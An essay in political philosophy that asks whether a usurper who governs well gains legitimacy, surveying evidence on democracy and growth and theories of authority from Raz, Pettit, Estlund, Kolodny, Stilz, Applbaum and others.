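Until about fifteen years ago, most economists thought democracy made little difference to growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), which used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, changed many minds. As Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) notes, income per head in the democracies was about four times as high as in the other countries, but that comparison is nearly useless because rich democracies differ from poor autocracies in many other ways.

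Acemoglu and colleagues instead followed countries whose political systems changed. Countries often democratize after a slump from which they might have recovered anyway, so the comparison accounted for how each country's income had been moving beforehand. They also used regional waves of democratization, which tend to push a country towards democracy for reasons outside its own economy. They found that democratization raises income per head by about 20 per cent in the long run, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year over twenty-five years.

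Eberhardt, in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showed that dropping a few observations could change the estimates considerably. When he let the effect of democracy differ between countries and accounted for shocks that hit many countries at once, he still found a lasting benefit, but it was about half as large. Any such figure warrants caution, because there are too few countries in the world to measure a modest effect well. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* shows that with 75 countries in the data, democracy would have to make a country about 24 per cent richer for researchers to detect the effect reliably.

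### Growth seen from space

All of these studies rely on government statistics, and an autocrat whose standing depends on growth has reason to exaggerate it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked the figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places get brighter as they get richer, and governments cannot easily falsify the satellite measurements.

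Martinez compared 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that the same increase in night-time light went with more reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. He explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that the excess is in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot check. Trade figures, which other countries also record, show no sign of exaggeration.

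Small exaggerations of annual growth compound over time. A government that reports 8 per cent growth every year for twenty years is claiming that its economy has become 4.7 times as large. If the true rate was 5.9 per cent, the economy became 3.2 times as large, which is still impressive. The 35 per cent exaggeration is an average, so it may not hold for China or Singapore, and the link between light and output differs from country to country. Estimates that allow for these differences show less manipulation. But if autocrats exaggerate growth at all, even the studies that found it disappointing overestimated it.

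### When the ruler did succeed

These figures are most useful before anyone takes power. Someone deciding whether to support a coup by a promising general should assume that he will probably be mediocre, and that he is more likely to be terrible than excellent. Twenty years later, the odds matter less because people can judge his actual record. If he did make the country peaceful and rich, the fact that most generals don't does not refute his claim that his results legitimate his rule.

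When a country prospers under an autocrat, his admirers still have to show that he caused the prosperity and that it will continue. Past growth is a weak guide to growth in the rest of his time in office, and a weaker one to growth under his successor. Even if his admirers could show both, a regression could not establish whether his subjects have a duty to obey him. Likewise, if autocracies had grown two points faster than democracies, people who hold the procedural view would have no reason to give it up.

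The evidence matters much more to instrumentalists, who have to act on expected results. On these figures, they should oppose almost every coup proposed for the public good. They can still hold that the rare usurper who succeeds has gained a right to rule.

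## 1986 to 2024: the case that good results can justify authority

An instrumentalist who thinks a successful usurper has gained a right to rule must explain how skill in governing could give other people a duty to obey. Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, offered the best-known explanation in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a ruler has authority over people when obeying helps them do what they already had reason to do. Some later instrumentalists dropped the claim that people have a duty to obey and argued only that a ruler who gets good results may use power.

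### Raz's service conception

Raz called his account the service conception of authority and built it from three theses. According to the dependence thesis, rulers should base their orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. A doctor, for example, should prescribe what will cure the patient, regardless of what pays the doctor most. The reasons that apply to people include their duties to others, so the militia captain who declares a curfew should consider both the baker's safety and the baker's duty not to endanger his neighbours.

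According to the normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that apply to you by treating their orders as binding than by working out for yourself what to do. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine. Andy is more likely to take the right drug if he obeys his doctor, Eboo, so Eboo has authority over him about drugs. A ruler can also meet this condition without being an expert. An official who knows nothing about driving can choose a side of the road and fine anyone who uses the other, and everyone will be safer if they obey.

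According to the preemption thesis, an order is meant to replace a person's own weighing of reasons. If Mary asks her son Patrick to wash the dishes, he can weigh her request against his wish to play tennis. If she orders him to, he may still think about tennis, but he must not act on the thought. Similarly, once a court has given a binding judgment, neither side can rely on the original claim again. Raz thought that anyone who weighed an order against the reasons behind it would count those reasons twice, because the ruler should already have considered them.

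### Why obedience replaces judgement

Simple arithmetic gives Raz another argument for preemption. Suppose a woman in the besieged city has to decide every evening whether a certain street is safe. Her own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time. The captain, who hears from his patrols, issues a directive that is right 90 per cent of the time, and his mistakes are independent of hers. Over a hundred evenings, they should do about this well:

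| | Captain right | Captain wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| She is wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

She and the captain disagree on 34 evenings, and he is right on 27 of those, about 79 per cent. Her disagreement is therefore some evidence that he has made a mistake, but not enough to make her the better guide. If she overrides him every time they disagree, she is following her own judgement, and she is right on 70 evenings. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right on 80. She reaches 90 only by obeying every time, including on the seven evenings when she is right and he is wrong.

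Raz inferred that the woman gets the full benefit of the captain's knowledge only if she stops acting on her own assessment of the street. That inference fails if she can tell which of their disagreements come from the captain's mistakes. Raz allowed that an order might not bind people if it was clearly wrong, but he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a fraction, and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. Another answer might be out by thousands, and nobody could tell without doing the whole sum again. If the woman had to redo the captain's reasoning every night to look for large mistakes, she would lose most of the benefit of having a captain.

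The arithmetic also depends on how much other evidence she has. Suppose two neighbours are as reliable as she is and make independent mistakes. On the rare evenings when all three disagree with the captain, he is right only about 41 per cent of the time. If she obeyed him except on those evenings, she would be right on about 91 evenings in a hundred, one more than if she always obeyed him. So the captain's directive should not always replace everything else she knows. But Raz could reasonably answer that so small a gain isn't worth consulting the neighbours every night.

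### Authority over some people about some things

Because Raz's test compares how well a particular person does with and without someone's orders, the same ruler can have authority over one person and not another. Hershovitz imagines a sick doctor called Dave, whose mother likes to prescribe folk remedies. She has no authority over him about medicine, but Eboo might. Even if Dave knows slightly more than Eboo, he may be too worried about his own illness to think clearly.

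Raz applied the same reasoning to governments. An expert on drugs might have no duty to obey her government's rules on drug safety, though she must still obey its traffic laws. Since governments claim authority over everyone in their territory on almost every subject, Raz concluded that they generally claim more authority than they have. A usurper who governed well would therefore gain authority over some people on some subjects, but probably not the general right to rule that he claimed.

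Whether the baker does wrong by crossing his yard after curfew depends on how good his judgement is. If he can reliably tell when a walk is harmless, the captain's order doesn't help him and has no authority over him on that point. But perhaps people who make their own exceptions to the curfew tend to overestimate how well hidden they are. If the baker is one of them, he will do better over many nights by treating the curfew as binding, so he should stay indoors even on nights when going out would endanger nobody.

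Some decisions matter to people partly because they make them themselves. A marriage bureau might choose better husbands than most women do, but that would not give it the authority to choose them. Hershovitz notes that Raz already treated careers and friendships as exceptions in 1986. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz turned the exceptions into a general requirement, the independence condition. Under this condition, someone has authority over a matter only if it is more important for people to act on the right reasons in that matter than to decide for themselves. Raz also required that people be able to find out whether a ruler meets the conditions for authority, so a ruler whose success was secret would lack authority.

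None of these conditions concerns how the ruler gained power. Raz thought that a government usually needs effective control before it can have authority, since obeying an order to drive on the left helps nobody while everyone else drives on the right. This favours whoever is already in power, as Hume's principle of present possession did. Raz also reversed Locke's view of consent, arguing that people's consent to a government binds them only if the government passes some other test of legitimacy. Hershovitz, who agrees, compares consenting to a wicked ruler with promising to do something atrocious.

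But the test only compares obeying a ruler with having no ruler's guidance, so the captain could pass it even if a rival would do the job twice as well. Raz's argument therefore gives a usurper no claim to stay in power when people could safely replace him with somebody better.

### Darwall on the standing to command

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that Raz had explained why people should take good advice but not why anyone may command them. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall imagined that you are standing on someone's foot. The person might point out that it hurts, which is a reason to move that you could have noticed yourself. Or he might demand that you move because it is his foot, relying on his standing to make demands of you and hold you to account if you ignore them. Darwall thought all authority to command includes standing of this kind, and that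 nobody can acquire it just by knowing what others ought to do.

If Andy leaves his pills in a drawer, Eboo can call him foolish, but Andy has not wronged Eboo by disobeying him. Himma (2006) similarly objected to the normal justification thesis in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, arguing that being cleverer than other people does not give anyone a right to tell them what to do.

Raz's defenders can reply that the medicine example is misleading because Andy mostly harms himself, while many laws concern what people owe one another. The neighbours in the besieged city can already demand that each of them avoid endangering the rest. If the curfew is the best way to do that, anyone who breaks it has to answer to the neighbours. This explains why disobedience can be wrong, but the neighbours are the ones entitled to complain. The captain would need a further argument to show that he may demand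 obedience on their behalf, much as the levee builder needed one before he could collect what some households owed to others.

Another reply is that authority need not include a right to demand obedience. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, reject both Raz's conception and Darwall's, and start from the minimal idea that practical authority is normative authority over what people do, as opposed to what they believe. On that approach, Darwall cannot win by appealing to the meaning of "authority". But anyone who wants to use Raz to justify a ruler in punishing people still has to answer Darwall, because punishment is a way of holding people to account.

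### Hershovitz on procedure

Hershovitz's own objection is that a government can pass Raz's test however it reaches its decisions. People don't mind whether a good doctor reads the research herself or asks a colleague, but they do mind if a government decides important matters in secret or excludes some citizens from politics, even when its decisions are good. He thinks such a government may be illegitimate even if it passes Raz's test, and that a fair democracy may be legitimate even if it fails. He writes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". The argument counts against a usurper both because he took power without asking his subjects and because he governs without involving them.

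Hershovitz's reasons are that people should be able to take part in decisions that shape their lives, and that nobody is reliably better than others at discovering moral truths. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people who disagree about what justice requires still agree that famine is bad, and some governments are plainly better at preventing it. He admits that he has not fully defended democracy, and that a fair procedure could produce results so disastrous that people would no longer have to accept them. Rondel's *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) likewise argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority.

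Raz could argue that the reasons his test covers include reasons of procedure. If people have reason to follow fair democratic decisions, they would act better on their reasons by obeying a democracy than by obeying a usurper. Hershovitz rejects this reply because it would make the test empty, since any rival theory that turned out to be true could be included in the same way. He also thinks it misreads the test, which a law about prescription drugs passes if it helps people make better decisions about drugs, whoever wrote it.

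In work that Hershovitz quotes, Raz granted that participation in politics is valuable in itself and can justify "putting up with some shortfall" in a government's performance. But he still thought democracy owes its legitimacy to its ability to make sound decisions. Raz acknowledged in 2006 that many readers found his service conception implausible or too thin. He defended it against the complaint that legitimate government requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps through consent or belonging to the same community.

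Raz's critics could make a stronger case from the independence condition than from the special bond. They could argue that a people's choice of constitution is like a person's choice of husband, in that deciding for themselves matters more than deciding well. If so, no usurper could have authority over the constitution, however good his laws were. But a voter who loses an election has not decided for herself, and one who wins has decided very little, because the result would nearly always have been the same without her. The critics would therefore have to show that the condition protects groups as well as individuals.

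### Arneson on the right to a vote

The American philosopher Richard Arneson denied that people have any basic right to take part in government. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) and later articles, he pointed out that a vote is a small share of power over other people, since it helps decide what the state will force them to do. He thought that nobody has a basic right to power over others, just as nobody has a basic right to perform surgery on them. In his view, people should have such power only if giving it to them leads to better results, mainly by securing everyone's more fundamental rights. It follows that even the right to an equal vote depends on whether equal votes produce the best results.

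Arneson's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who treats democracy as the obvious default. A citizen has a strong claim to a say in her own life, but an election also gives her a say in her neighbours' lives. Arneson's opponents reply that an equal vote stops some citizens from being the superiors of others, and that this reason for having it doesn't depend on wanting to control anyone. Arneson thought it was no insult to give someone less power because he would use it badly, provided that was true.

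But the same premise, that nobody has a basic right to power over others, also counts against usurpers, who take a far larger share of power than any voter. A usurper can defend his power only by showing that his rule has better results than the alternatives. If the country would have grown as fast and been as free under an elected government, Arneson's argument doesn't justify his rule, however well he governed. Arneson thought that democracy usually does best in modern conditions.

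Butler, in *Democracy, Instrumentalism, and Power as a Trust*, defends instrumentalism by treating political power as a public trust that rulers hold for the public's benefit. The comparison is of limited help to a usurper. In English law, someone who chooses to run a trust without being its trustee acquires a trustee's duties. He must account to the beneficiaries for the money, and managing it well gives him no right to continue.

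Many people who value democracy for its own sake also let results decide in extreme cases. Hershovitz, for example, allows that democracy may require giving up too much. *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (2017) argues that, on almost all democratic theories, results often outweigh procedure in deciding whether to make extensive use of undemocratic procedures. If that is right, much of the dispute between instrumentalists and their opponents is about how high the stakes must be for results to decide.

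### Buchanan on power without a duty to obey

Allen Buchanan, another American philosopher, thought that theories of legitimacy had concentrated too much on the duty to obey. In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), he defined a legitimate government as one that is morally justified in wielding political power, by which he meant making and enforcing laws and trying to keep anyone else from doing so. A government can be justified in this if it does a credible job of protecting everyone's most basic human rights and respects those rights while doing so. Its subjects need not owe it obedience, though they may have other good reasons to comply with its laws, such as the harm that breaking them would do.

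Buchanan thought that people have a limited duty to help one another get the protection of just institutions, and that this duty can justify coercing them. His approach avoids most of Darwall's objection because the captain needs only permission to coerce, as in Wellman's argument from rescue.

He also required that a ruler not have wrongly deposed a legitimate government, so good results cannot by themselves excuse a wrongful seizure of power. And he held that once a country has the institutions it would need for democracy, its government must be democratic to be legitimate, because otherwise some people would wield power over their equals without justification. The militia captain might be legitimate at first, since the city's government had already fled and he deposed nobody. He would lose that legitimacy once the neighbours could hold an election. A general who overthrew a decent elected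 government would not be legitimate unless something later made up for the wrongful way he took power.

### Brinkmann's instrumentalism

Matthias Brinkmann defends a more thorough instrumentalism in *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy* (2024). He argues that political power is legitimate to the extent that it promotes justice effectively. Oberdiek (2025) explains in his *Review* of the book that Brinkmann calls power legitimate when using it is morally permissible, even if the government has no authority and no one has a duty to obey. For Brinkmann, consent and democratic procedures are valuable if they help to promote justice, but neither is an independent source of legitimacy.

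This does not make every rich autocracy legitimate. In *An Abstract Theory of Justice*, a chapter of the book, Brinkmann bases justice on people's welfare and dignity. Justice includes both aims, which are outcomes governments should try to bring about, and constraints, which are things nobody should ever do. According to Oberdiek, Brinkmann gives no definitive account of justice, saying only that it would be broadly liberal, and he would not regard Xi Jinping's government as legitimate, although other governments recognize it.

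Separating legitimacy from authority makes the theory easier to defend, but it probably gives a usurper less than he wants, because a mere permission to rule does not oblige his rivals to stand aside. An instrumentalist would need a further argument to show that they must stand aside, perhaps Waldron's point that rival enforcers will fight.

Brinkmann's earlier article, *Political Anti-Intentionalism* (2017), argues that a ruler's intentions do not by themselves affect whether a policy is legitimate. Brinkmann imagines religious fanatics who win a fair election and, following every legal procedure, make the welfare system much more just because they want to bring about the Kingdom of God. He thinks their policy is fully legitimate. By the same reasoning, it would not matter in itself whether a usurper governed well out of kindness or vanity.

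But intentions can matter indirectly. Brinkmann also describes a gangster who queues and pays for his coffee like anyone else, but would fly into a rage and hurt the seller if the service were slow. This is worse than an ordinary purchase because of the risk to the seller. A usurper who protects his subjects' rights only while it suits him exposes them to a similar risk, even if he never violates those rights. An instrumentalist can count that risk against him without condemning his motives.

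### Whether the theory would license a coup

A ruler who asked at every step which action would be most just might promote justice badly. Brinkmann therefore proposes an indirect instrumentalism, in which people should often pursue justice by following other standards, such as whether a law is valid or whether a decision came from a democratic procedure. A judge who applies the law may do more for justice over a career than one who decides each case by her own idea of what is fair. The reasoning resembles Raz's arithmetic about the captain and the woman, except that here it is the powerful who should distrust their own judgement. Hume defended his five sources of title in much the same way.

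Suppose that ten generals in ten different countries each sincerely believe that a coup would make their country more just, and that only one of them is right. If all ten follow a rule against coups, one country misses an improvement, and the other nine avoid a disaster or at least a disappointment. Since all ten are equally sincere, none of them can reliably tell which one is right. An indirect instrumentalist should therefore tell all ten not to attempt a coup.

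The theory does not rule out all coups. If a government is killing its own people and no lawful means could stop it, a rule that forbade removing it would promote justice badly. Any coup would still have to respect the constraints, so its leaders could not murder innocent people to bring later prosperity. A bloodless seizure of power is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether ruling people without their consent violates their dignity. Brinkmann argues that the substantive parts of justice matter more than the procedural parts, which suggests he would give the lack of a vote less weight than the loss of other freedoms.

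A general who breaks the rule against seizing power, and does more good than he would have by obeying it, is a problem for any indirect theory. If the rule is only a guide for people who cannot foresee the results, his coup may have been legitimate all along, although he had no good reason to think so. If breaking the rule always makes a coup illegitimate, the instrumentalist has to condemn one that did more for justice than obedience would have done. She can reply that rules deter people only if they have few exceptions. A general who expects success to excuse him has one more reason to gamble, and his subjects suffer most of the harm if he loses.

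Even if the coup was wrong, the general's later rule may be permissible. Once he has governed well for twenty years, the harm of removing him may be reason enough to leave him in place, as it was for Hume. But if he could hand power to an elected government that would protect people's rights equally well, and that they could remove if it stopped doing so, an instrumentalist has good reason to say he should.

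## 1997 to 2023: the case that good results are never enough

Some philosophers think a general who rules well without consent should hand over power even if an elected government would do somewhat worse, because his subjects have a complaint that remains even if they prosper. They disagree about what the complaint is. Philip Pettit thinks the subjects live at the general's mercy. David Estlund thinks that being correct does not entitle anyone to rule. Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny object that the general ranks above everyone else, and theorists of self-determination object that he has taken a people's government away from them. A ruler might be able to remedy some of these complaints but not others.

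### The kindly master

Pettit, an Irish philosopher, revived a Roman idea of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). The Romans held that a slave with a gentle master was still unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his master let him. Pettit concluded that freedom is the absence of domination, which is subjection to a power that can interfere at will and that its subjects do not control.

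In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts with individual choices. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. He dominates the choice if he could do any of this more or less at will, even if he never does. For example, an employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say what she likes. Pettit thinks domination becomes a serious wrong when it affects a person's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing her own affairs. She is secure enough if she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A benevolent usurper's subjects lack this security, however well he treats them.

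The instrumentalist replies that possible interference matters only in proportion to its likelihood. The political philosopher Matthew Kramer imagined a giant who could easily dominate his neighbours but is so gentle that he prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thought the giant hardly reduces anyone's freedom. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a slave's master will interfere with him this year, and one chance in ten that a press gang will seize a free labourer and put him on a warship. If only the likelihood counts, the slave has less to complain about than the labourer.

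Pettit answers by distinguishing power that someone already has from power that someone might acquire. If a stranger might one day gain power over you, you should worry in proportion to how likely that is. If he already has it, you have a further worry, because you are acting by his permission, however unlikely he is to withdraw it.

An instrumentalist can still ask what there is to worry about if the master will never use his power. Pettit makes this harder for himself to answer by allowing that social norms or the threat of ostracism may be enough, without the law, to stop a rich man from abusing his power. If norms protect people by making abuse unlikely, a kind character might seem to protect them just as well. The best answer is that only the master controls his own kindness, while the neighbours control the threat of ostracism, which still restrains the rich man if he stops being kind.

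That is a good reason to prefer norms and laws to kindness, but part of it concerns risk, which instrumentalists already take into account. The rest is the claim that living at somebody's mercy is bad even when there is no risk. The example of the slave makes this claim attractive, but real slavery is wrong in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of them people are reacting to. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined".

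All governments interfere with people, so Pettit also has to explain how a government could avoid dominating its citizens. He describes three powers that citizens must take away from it. The first is the power to keep people inside the country, and the second is the power to treat like cases differently. A usurper could stop using both by opening the borders and letting the courts apply the same rules to everyone, but for Pettit this restraint would not be enough unless the people could enforce it. The third is the power to impose any general laws the ruler likes. Citizens limit this power by choosing who governs and by challenging decisions in the courts, the press and the streets.

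If the controls on government are good enough, a citizen who loses a political argument can put it down to bad luck. If the government decides to build a prison behind her house, for example, she has good reason to think the system would have made the same decision even if nobody in office disliked her. A usurper's subject has no such reason, because the decision depended on what the usurper wanted.

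The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected that a people strong enough to control its government could also crush any one of its members, so everybody is dominated anyway. Pettit replies that citizens who check a government are following a limited plan, much as drivers follow the rules of the road. Drivers can cooperate to avoid collisions, but have no plan for attacking cyclists together. For the same reason, Pettit rejects the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie's suggestion that a despot's subjects could end his rule just by withdrawing their support. Each subject obeys because he expects the others to, and they have no shared plan for stopping. A usurper therefore cannot claim that his subjects control him just because he would fall if they all disobeyed at once.

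### Knowing better

In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher Estlund (2007) accepts, as many democrats would not, that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. Like Himma, he denies that this ability gives them authority, and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what is best for a patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

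Few people have consented to their government either, so Estlund needs a test other than consent. He holds that nobody has authority or may legitimately coerce others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He adds that any group's claim to know best will be open to some qualified objection, and concludes that no group may rule on the grounds that it knows best.

Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose that one religion is true and its leaders know what God wants the government to do. If those who know best should rule, these leaders should rule even over people who sincerely doubt that they have this knowledge. Estlund thinks that even if the pope had a direct line to God, it would not follow that he may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

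Not everyone's objection counts. A man who thinks his race should rule the others has a disqualified point of view, so his refusal to accept political equality carries no weight. But a false view can still qualify. In the example, God exists and the atheists are mistaken, yet Estlund thinks the pope must still justify himself to them.

Estlund does care about results. If all that mattered were a fair procedure, he points out, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally because nobody can influence the outcome. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A proper verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because juries are better than chance at finding the truth. A vigilante who punishes only the guilty may be more accurate than any jury, but he still has no right to punish. For Estlund, a usurper who always chooses the best policy similarly has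 no right to rule.

The instrumentalist's best reply is that many sensible people, including most instrumentalists, reject the test that political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. If their point of view is qualified, the test fails by its own standard. Estlund answered that people who reject the test are disqualified on that question. He saw that a sect could protect its own doctrine in the same way, by declaring that only its members' objections count, so he added that the test must also be true.

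But if the truth of a principle is enough to bind people who reject it, the instrumentalist can ask why the truth of the expert's claim is not enough too. Estlund could reply that his principle only limits power, while the expert's claim would give the expert power. The difference is real, but instrumentalists have no obvious reason to think it decisive, since people can also die when a limit on power keeps out a ruler who would have prevented a famine.

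A record of success also differs from a revelation, because anybody can see whether there has been a war. Estlund's argument is weakest against a ruler whose achievements are this easy to see. He can still reply that people may accept the record but doubt that it shows good judgement about what justice requires. A ruling group may also have biases that nobody has yet identified, so people can reasonably doubt its judgement without being able to say where it has gone wrong.

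Estlund's own theory of authority gives some support to an emergency ruler's claim. Consent theorists agree that a threat can cancel a person's consent. Estlund argues that a refusal can also be cancelled if it is wrong, so people are sometimes bound as if they had consented. After a plane crash, for example, a passenger may have to obey a flight attendant who tells him to help the injured. The militia captain of the besieged city might claim authority over his neighbours on the same grounds, but only until they could set up a government acceptable to all qualified points of view.

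### Standing above other people

Christiano, an American political philosopher, starts from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he adds that people are biased towards their own interests and understand other people's lives badly, even when they are trying to be fair. A person without a vote therefore has good reason to suspect that those in power are neglecting her interests. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz, 2015) quotes Christiano's view that doing justice is not enough, because "it must be seen to be done". Citizens disagree about which laws treat them equally, but they can all see whether they have an equal vote. Christiano concludes that democracy is necessary for treating people publicly as equals, and that a majority loses its authority if it takes away a minority's vote or basic freedoms.

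A usurper could make some kinds of equality visible without giving up power. He could publish his accounts, pay the same taxes as everybody else and let the courts try his relatives. Christiano would answer that the usurper's subjects will still disagree with him about what fairness requires, and that his opinion will always prevail. This answer is convincing about disputed matters such as schools and taxes, but much less so about famine, which people agree should be prevented.

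Kolodny thinks that democrats should appeal directly to the objection to having a superior. He developed the argument in two articles titled "Rule Over None" (2014) and applied it to much of political philosophy in *The Pecking Order* (2023), where he argues that neither freedom nor the fair distribution of goods can fully explain familiar ideas such as the rule of law and the objection to paternalism. He holds that people also have a claim not to stand in a relation of inferiority to another person. On this account, the kindly master's slave could still object to having a master even if he had everything else he wanted.

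The superior must be a human being, which matters if machines govern. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it would be a category mistake to rank a citizen below a collective body such as the state. But a citizen can be inferior to the particular people who make the state's decisions. Kolodny objects to an inequality of power when a person cannot easily escape it and it affects most of what she does, as it does between officials and the people they govern. He does not object to a surgeon's great power over a patient, which lasts only an afternoon and covers only one part of the patient's life.

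Elections also seem to create superiors, since a president can give orders that a bus driver has to obey. Kolodny replies that a president need not be anyone's superior if several conditions hold. There must be impersonal reasons for the office to exist, and the president must use its powers only for such reasons. The president must obey the same laws as the citizens and answer to them, while they do not have to answer to the president. All citizens must also have an equal opportunity to influence how the president uses power.

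Kolodny measures formal influence by the chance that a person's vote would decide the outcome if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. Suppose five citizens decide by majority. If they have one vote each, a citizen's vote is decisive when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns. If one citizen has three votes and the others have one each, his votes are decisive in 14 of the 16 patterns, and each of the others is decisive in only 2. If a usurper rules alone, he is decisive in all 16 patterns and his subjects are decisive in none.

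Formal equality guarantees little. By this measure, a minority of 40 per cent of the voters that loses every election has as much influence as anyone else, because the measure leaves out how people actually vote. Pettit criticizes it as too undemanding, and Kolodny himself calls the assumption behind it "utterly artificial and unrealistic". He also leaves open whether officials could avoid being superiors without giving citizens equal influence. If that is right, the argument from inferiority might not require elections.

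Pettit finds another gap in Kolodny's argument. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife Nora. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Nora is not Torvald's inferior unless he uses or welcomes that power, or she submits to it. So if Torvald has goodwill toward Nora and regrets having the power, she has no complaint of inferiority, although the law still leaves her at his mercy. A modest usurper who hated deference might escape Kolodny's objection in the same way, but Pettit's would still apply.

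Instrumentalists can accept that inferiority is bad and ask how bad. A mother might sensibly choose to have a superior if her child would die of cholera under an elected government but live under a usurper. Kolodny's argument doesn't show that equal standing outweighs the child's life. But the mother may still object to her inferior position while being grateful for the clean water. The argument gives more reason to think that the usurper owes her something besides clean water than to think that she should prefer the elected government whatever the consequences.

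### Annexing a neighbour

Political equality between individuals does not settle which people should govern themselves together. Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), imagines that Sweden takes over Canada without violence or permission. It governs justly, keeps up the social services and gives every Canadian an equal say in the enlarged state. Canadians have no superiors, but most people would still think Sweden had wronged them.

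Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), to which Valentini was responding, argues that colonialism is wrong partly because of how the political association begins. Ypi holds that political groups should meet as equals and settle the terms of any association together, so even benign colonial rule is wrong if one side imposes it. She compares such imposed rule to a forced marriage. Citizens born into an ordinary state have not consented either, but she thinks they are more like children in a family, who will eventually help to run the household. She also thinks that a group may have a duty to accept a fair offer of association, but that the other side may not force it to join if it refuses.

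Valentini objects that a consent requirement would also condemn modern Sweden's rule over the Swedes. Valentini adds that if Ypi means the consent of the group as a whole, a tyrannical state might refuse a takeover that its subjects would welcome, and its refusal should not count. On Valentini's view, groups matter only because of what they do for the people in them.

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman had offered a way round this in 2009. They argued that a state earns a right of self-determination by protecting human rights, and that this right belongs to its people as a group. Annexing Canada would violate it, while removing a murderous dictator might not. Because the right belongs to the group, a people could also use it to choose an undemocratic government, and no dissenter would be wronged merely because she preferred democracy. Many democrats dislike this consequence. The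 theory would support the authority of a king whom the people had chosen, but not that of a usurper.

The political theorist Anna Stilz explains why individual votes are not enough. In her example, France overthrows Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives the Libyans the same votes as the French. France could first hold a referendum on the annexation in which everyone in both countries had one vote, but the French would win easily because they outnumber the Libyans by more than ten to one. Stilz thinks the Libyans could still object that they had no separate say. She points out that Ireland elected members to the British Parliament from 1801 until independence, and few people now think this satisfied the Irish demand to govern themselves.

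Stilz distinguishes people's interests as "takers", who benefit from institutions, from their interests as "makers", who create and sustain them. Citizens make a state by paying taxes, obeying its laws and cooperating with its officials. If they do this willingly, the state is partly their own work, and another state that protected them equally well would not be a full substitute. Albert Einstein reportedly said that his allegiance to a government was a business matter, like his relationship with a life insurance company. People who all shared this attitude would lose nothing if another state benignly annexed theirs, but Stilz thinks most people would protest.

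Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, compares a people to a married couple deciding how to raise their children. An outsider who forces a decision on them wrongs both, even the one who already wanted that decision, because both had an interest in deciding together. This explains how a Swedish annexation of Canada could wrong even Canadians who prefer Swedish policies. It also covers a usurper from inside the country, who stops his fellow citizens from deciding together just as a foreigner would.

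Valentini gives the instrumentalist the best reply. Real takeovers are nearly always violent and driven by greed, so people have good reason to condemn them all, and they still do so when a philosopher describes a peaceful one that is very unlikely to happen. If so, their reaction to the Swedish case is poor evidence that a perfectly benign takeover would be wrong. Valentini does not insist on this explanation, and also considers that annexation might defeat a legitimate interest of the kind Stilz describes.

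The reply is a good reason to distrust a gut reaction to the Swedes, but it does not refute Stilz's argument, which relies on what citizens care about. Instrumentalists could agree with Stilz that losing a government they value harms citizens, and still approve of the annexation if its benefits were large enough. The disagreement also becomes smaller if the annexed government was unjust. Wellman argues in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) that people's right to make their own poor choices does not extend to violating the rights of others. If so, a people's wish to govern itself gives it no obvious claim to be left alone while it mistreats a minority.

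### Applbaum on free peoples

Arthur Applbaum, a political theorist at Harvard, combines several of these concerns in *Legitimacy* (2019). He holds that a government rules legitimately only if it is a free group agent made up of free citizens. This means the citizens must be able to act together through their government and remain free while they do so.

Applbaum sets three requirements for legitimacy. The government must secure basic rights, citizens must have an equal say in choosing who governs, and the government must be coherent enough to make decisions for reasons and carry them out. A usurper could meet the first and third better than many democracies do, but he fails the second, and Applbaum calls this failure despotism, or tyranny in title. If such a ruler builds a railway, he has acted and his subjects have at most helped, whereas if an elected government builds one, the citizens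 have built it together, including those who voted against it.

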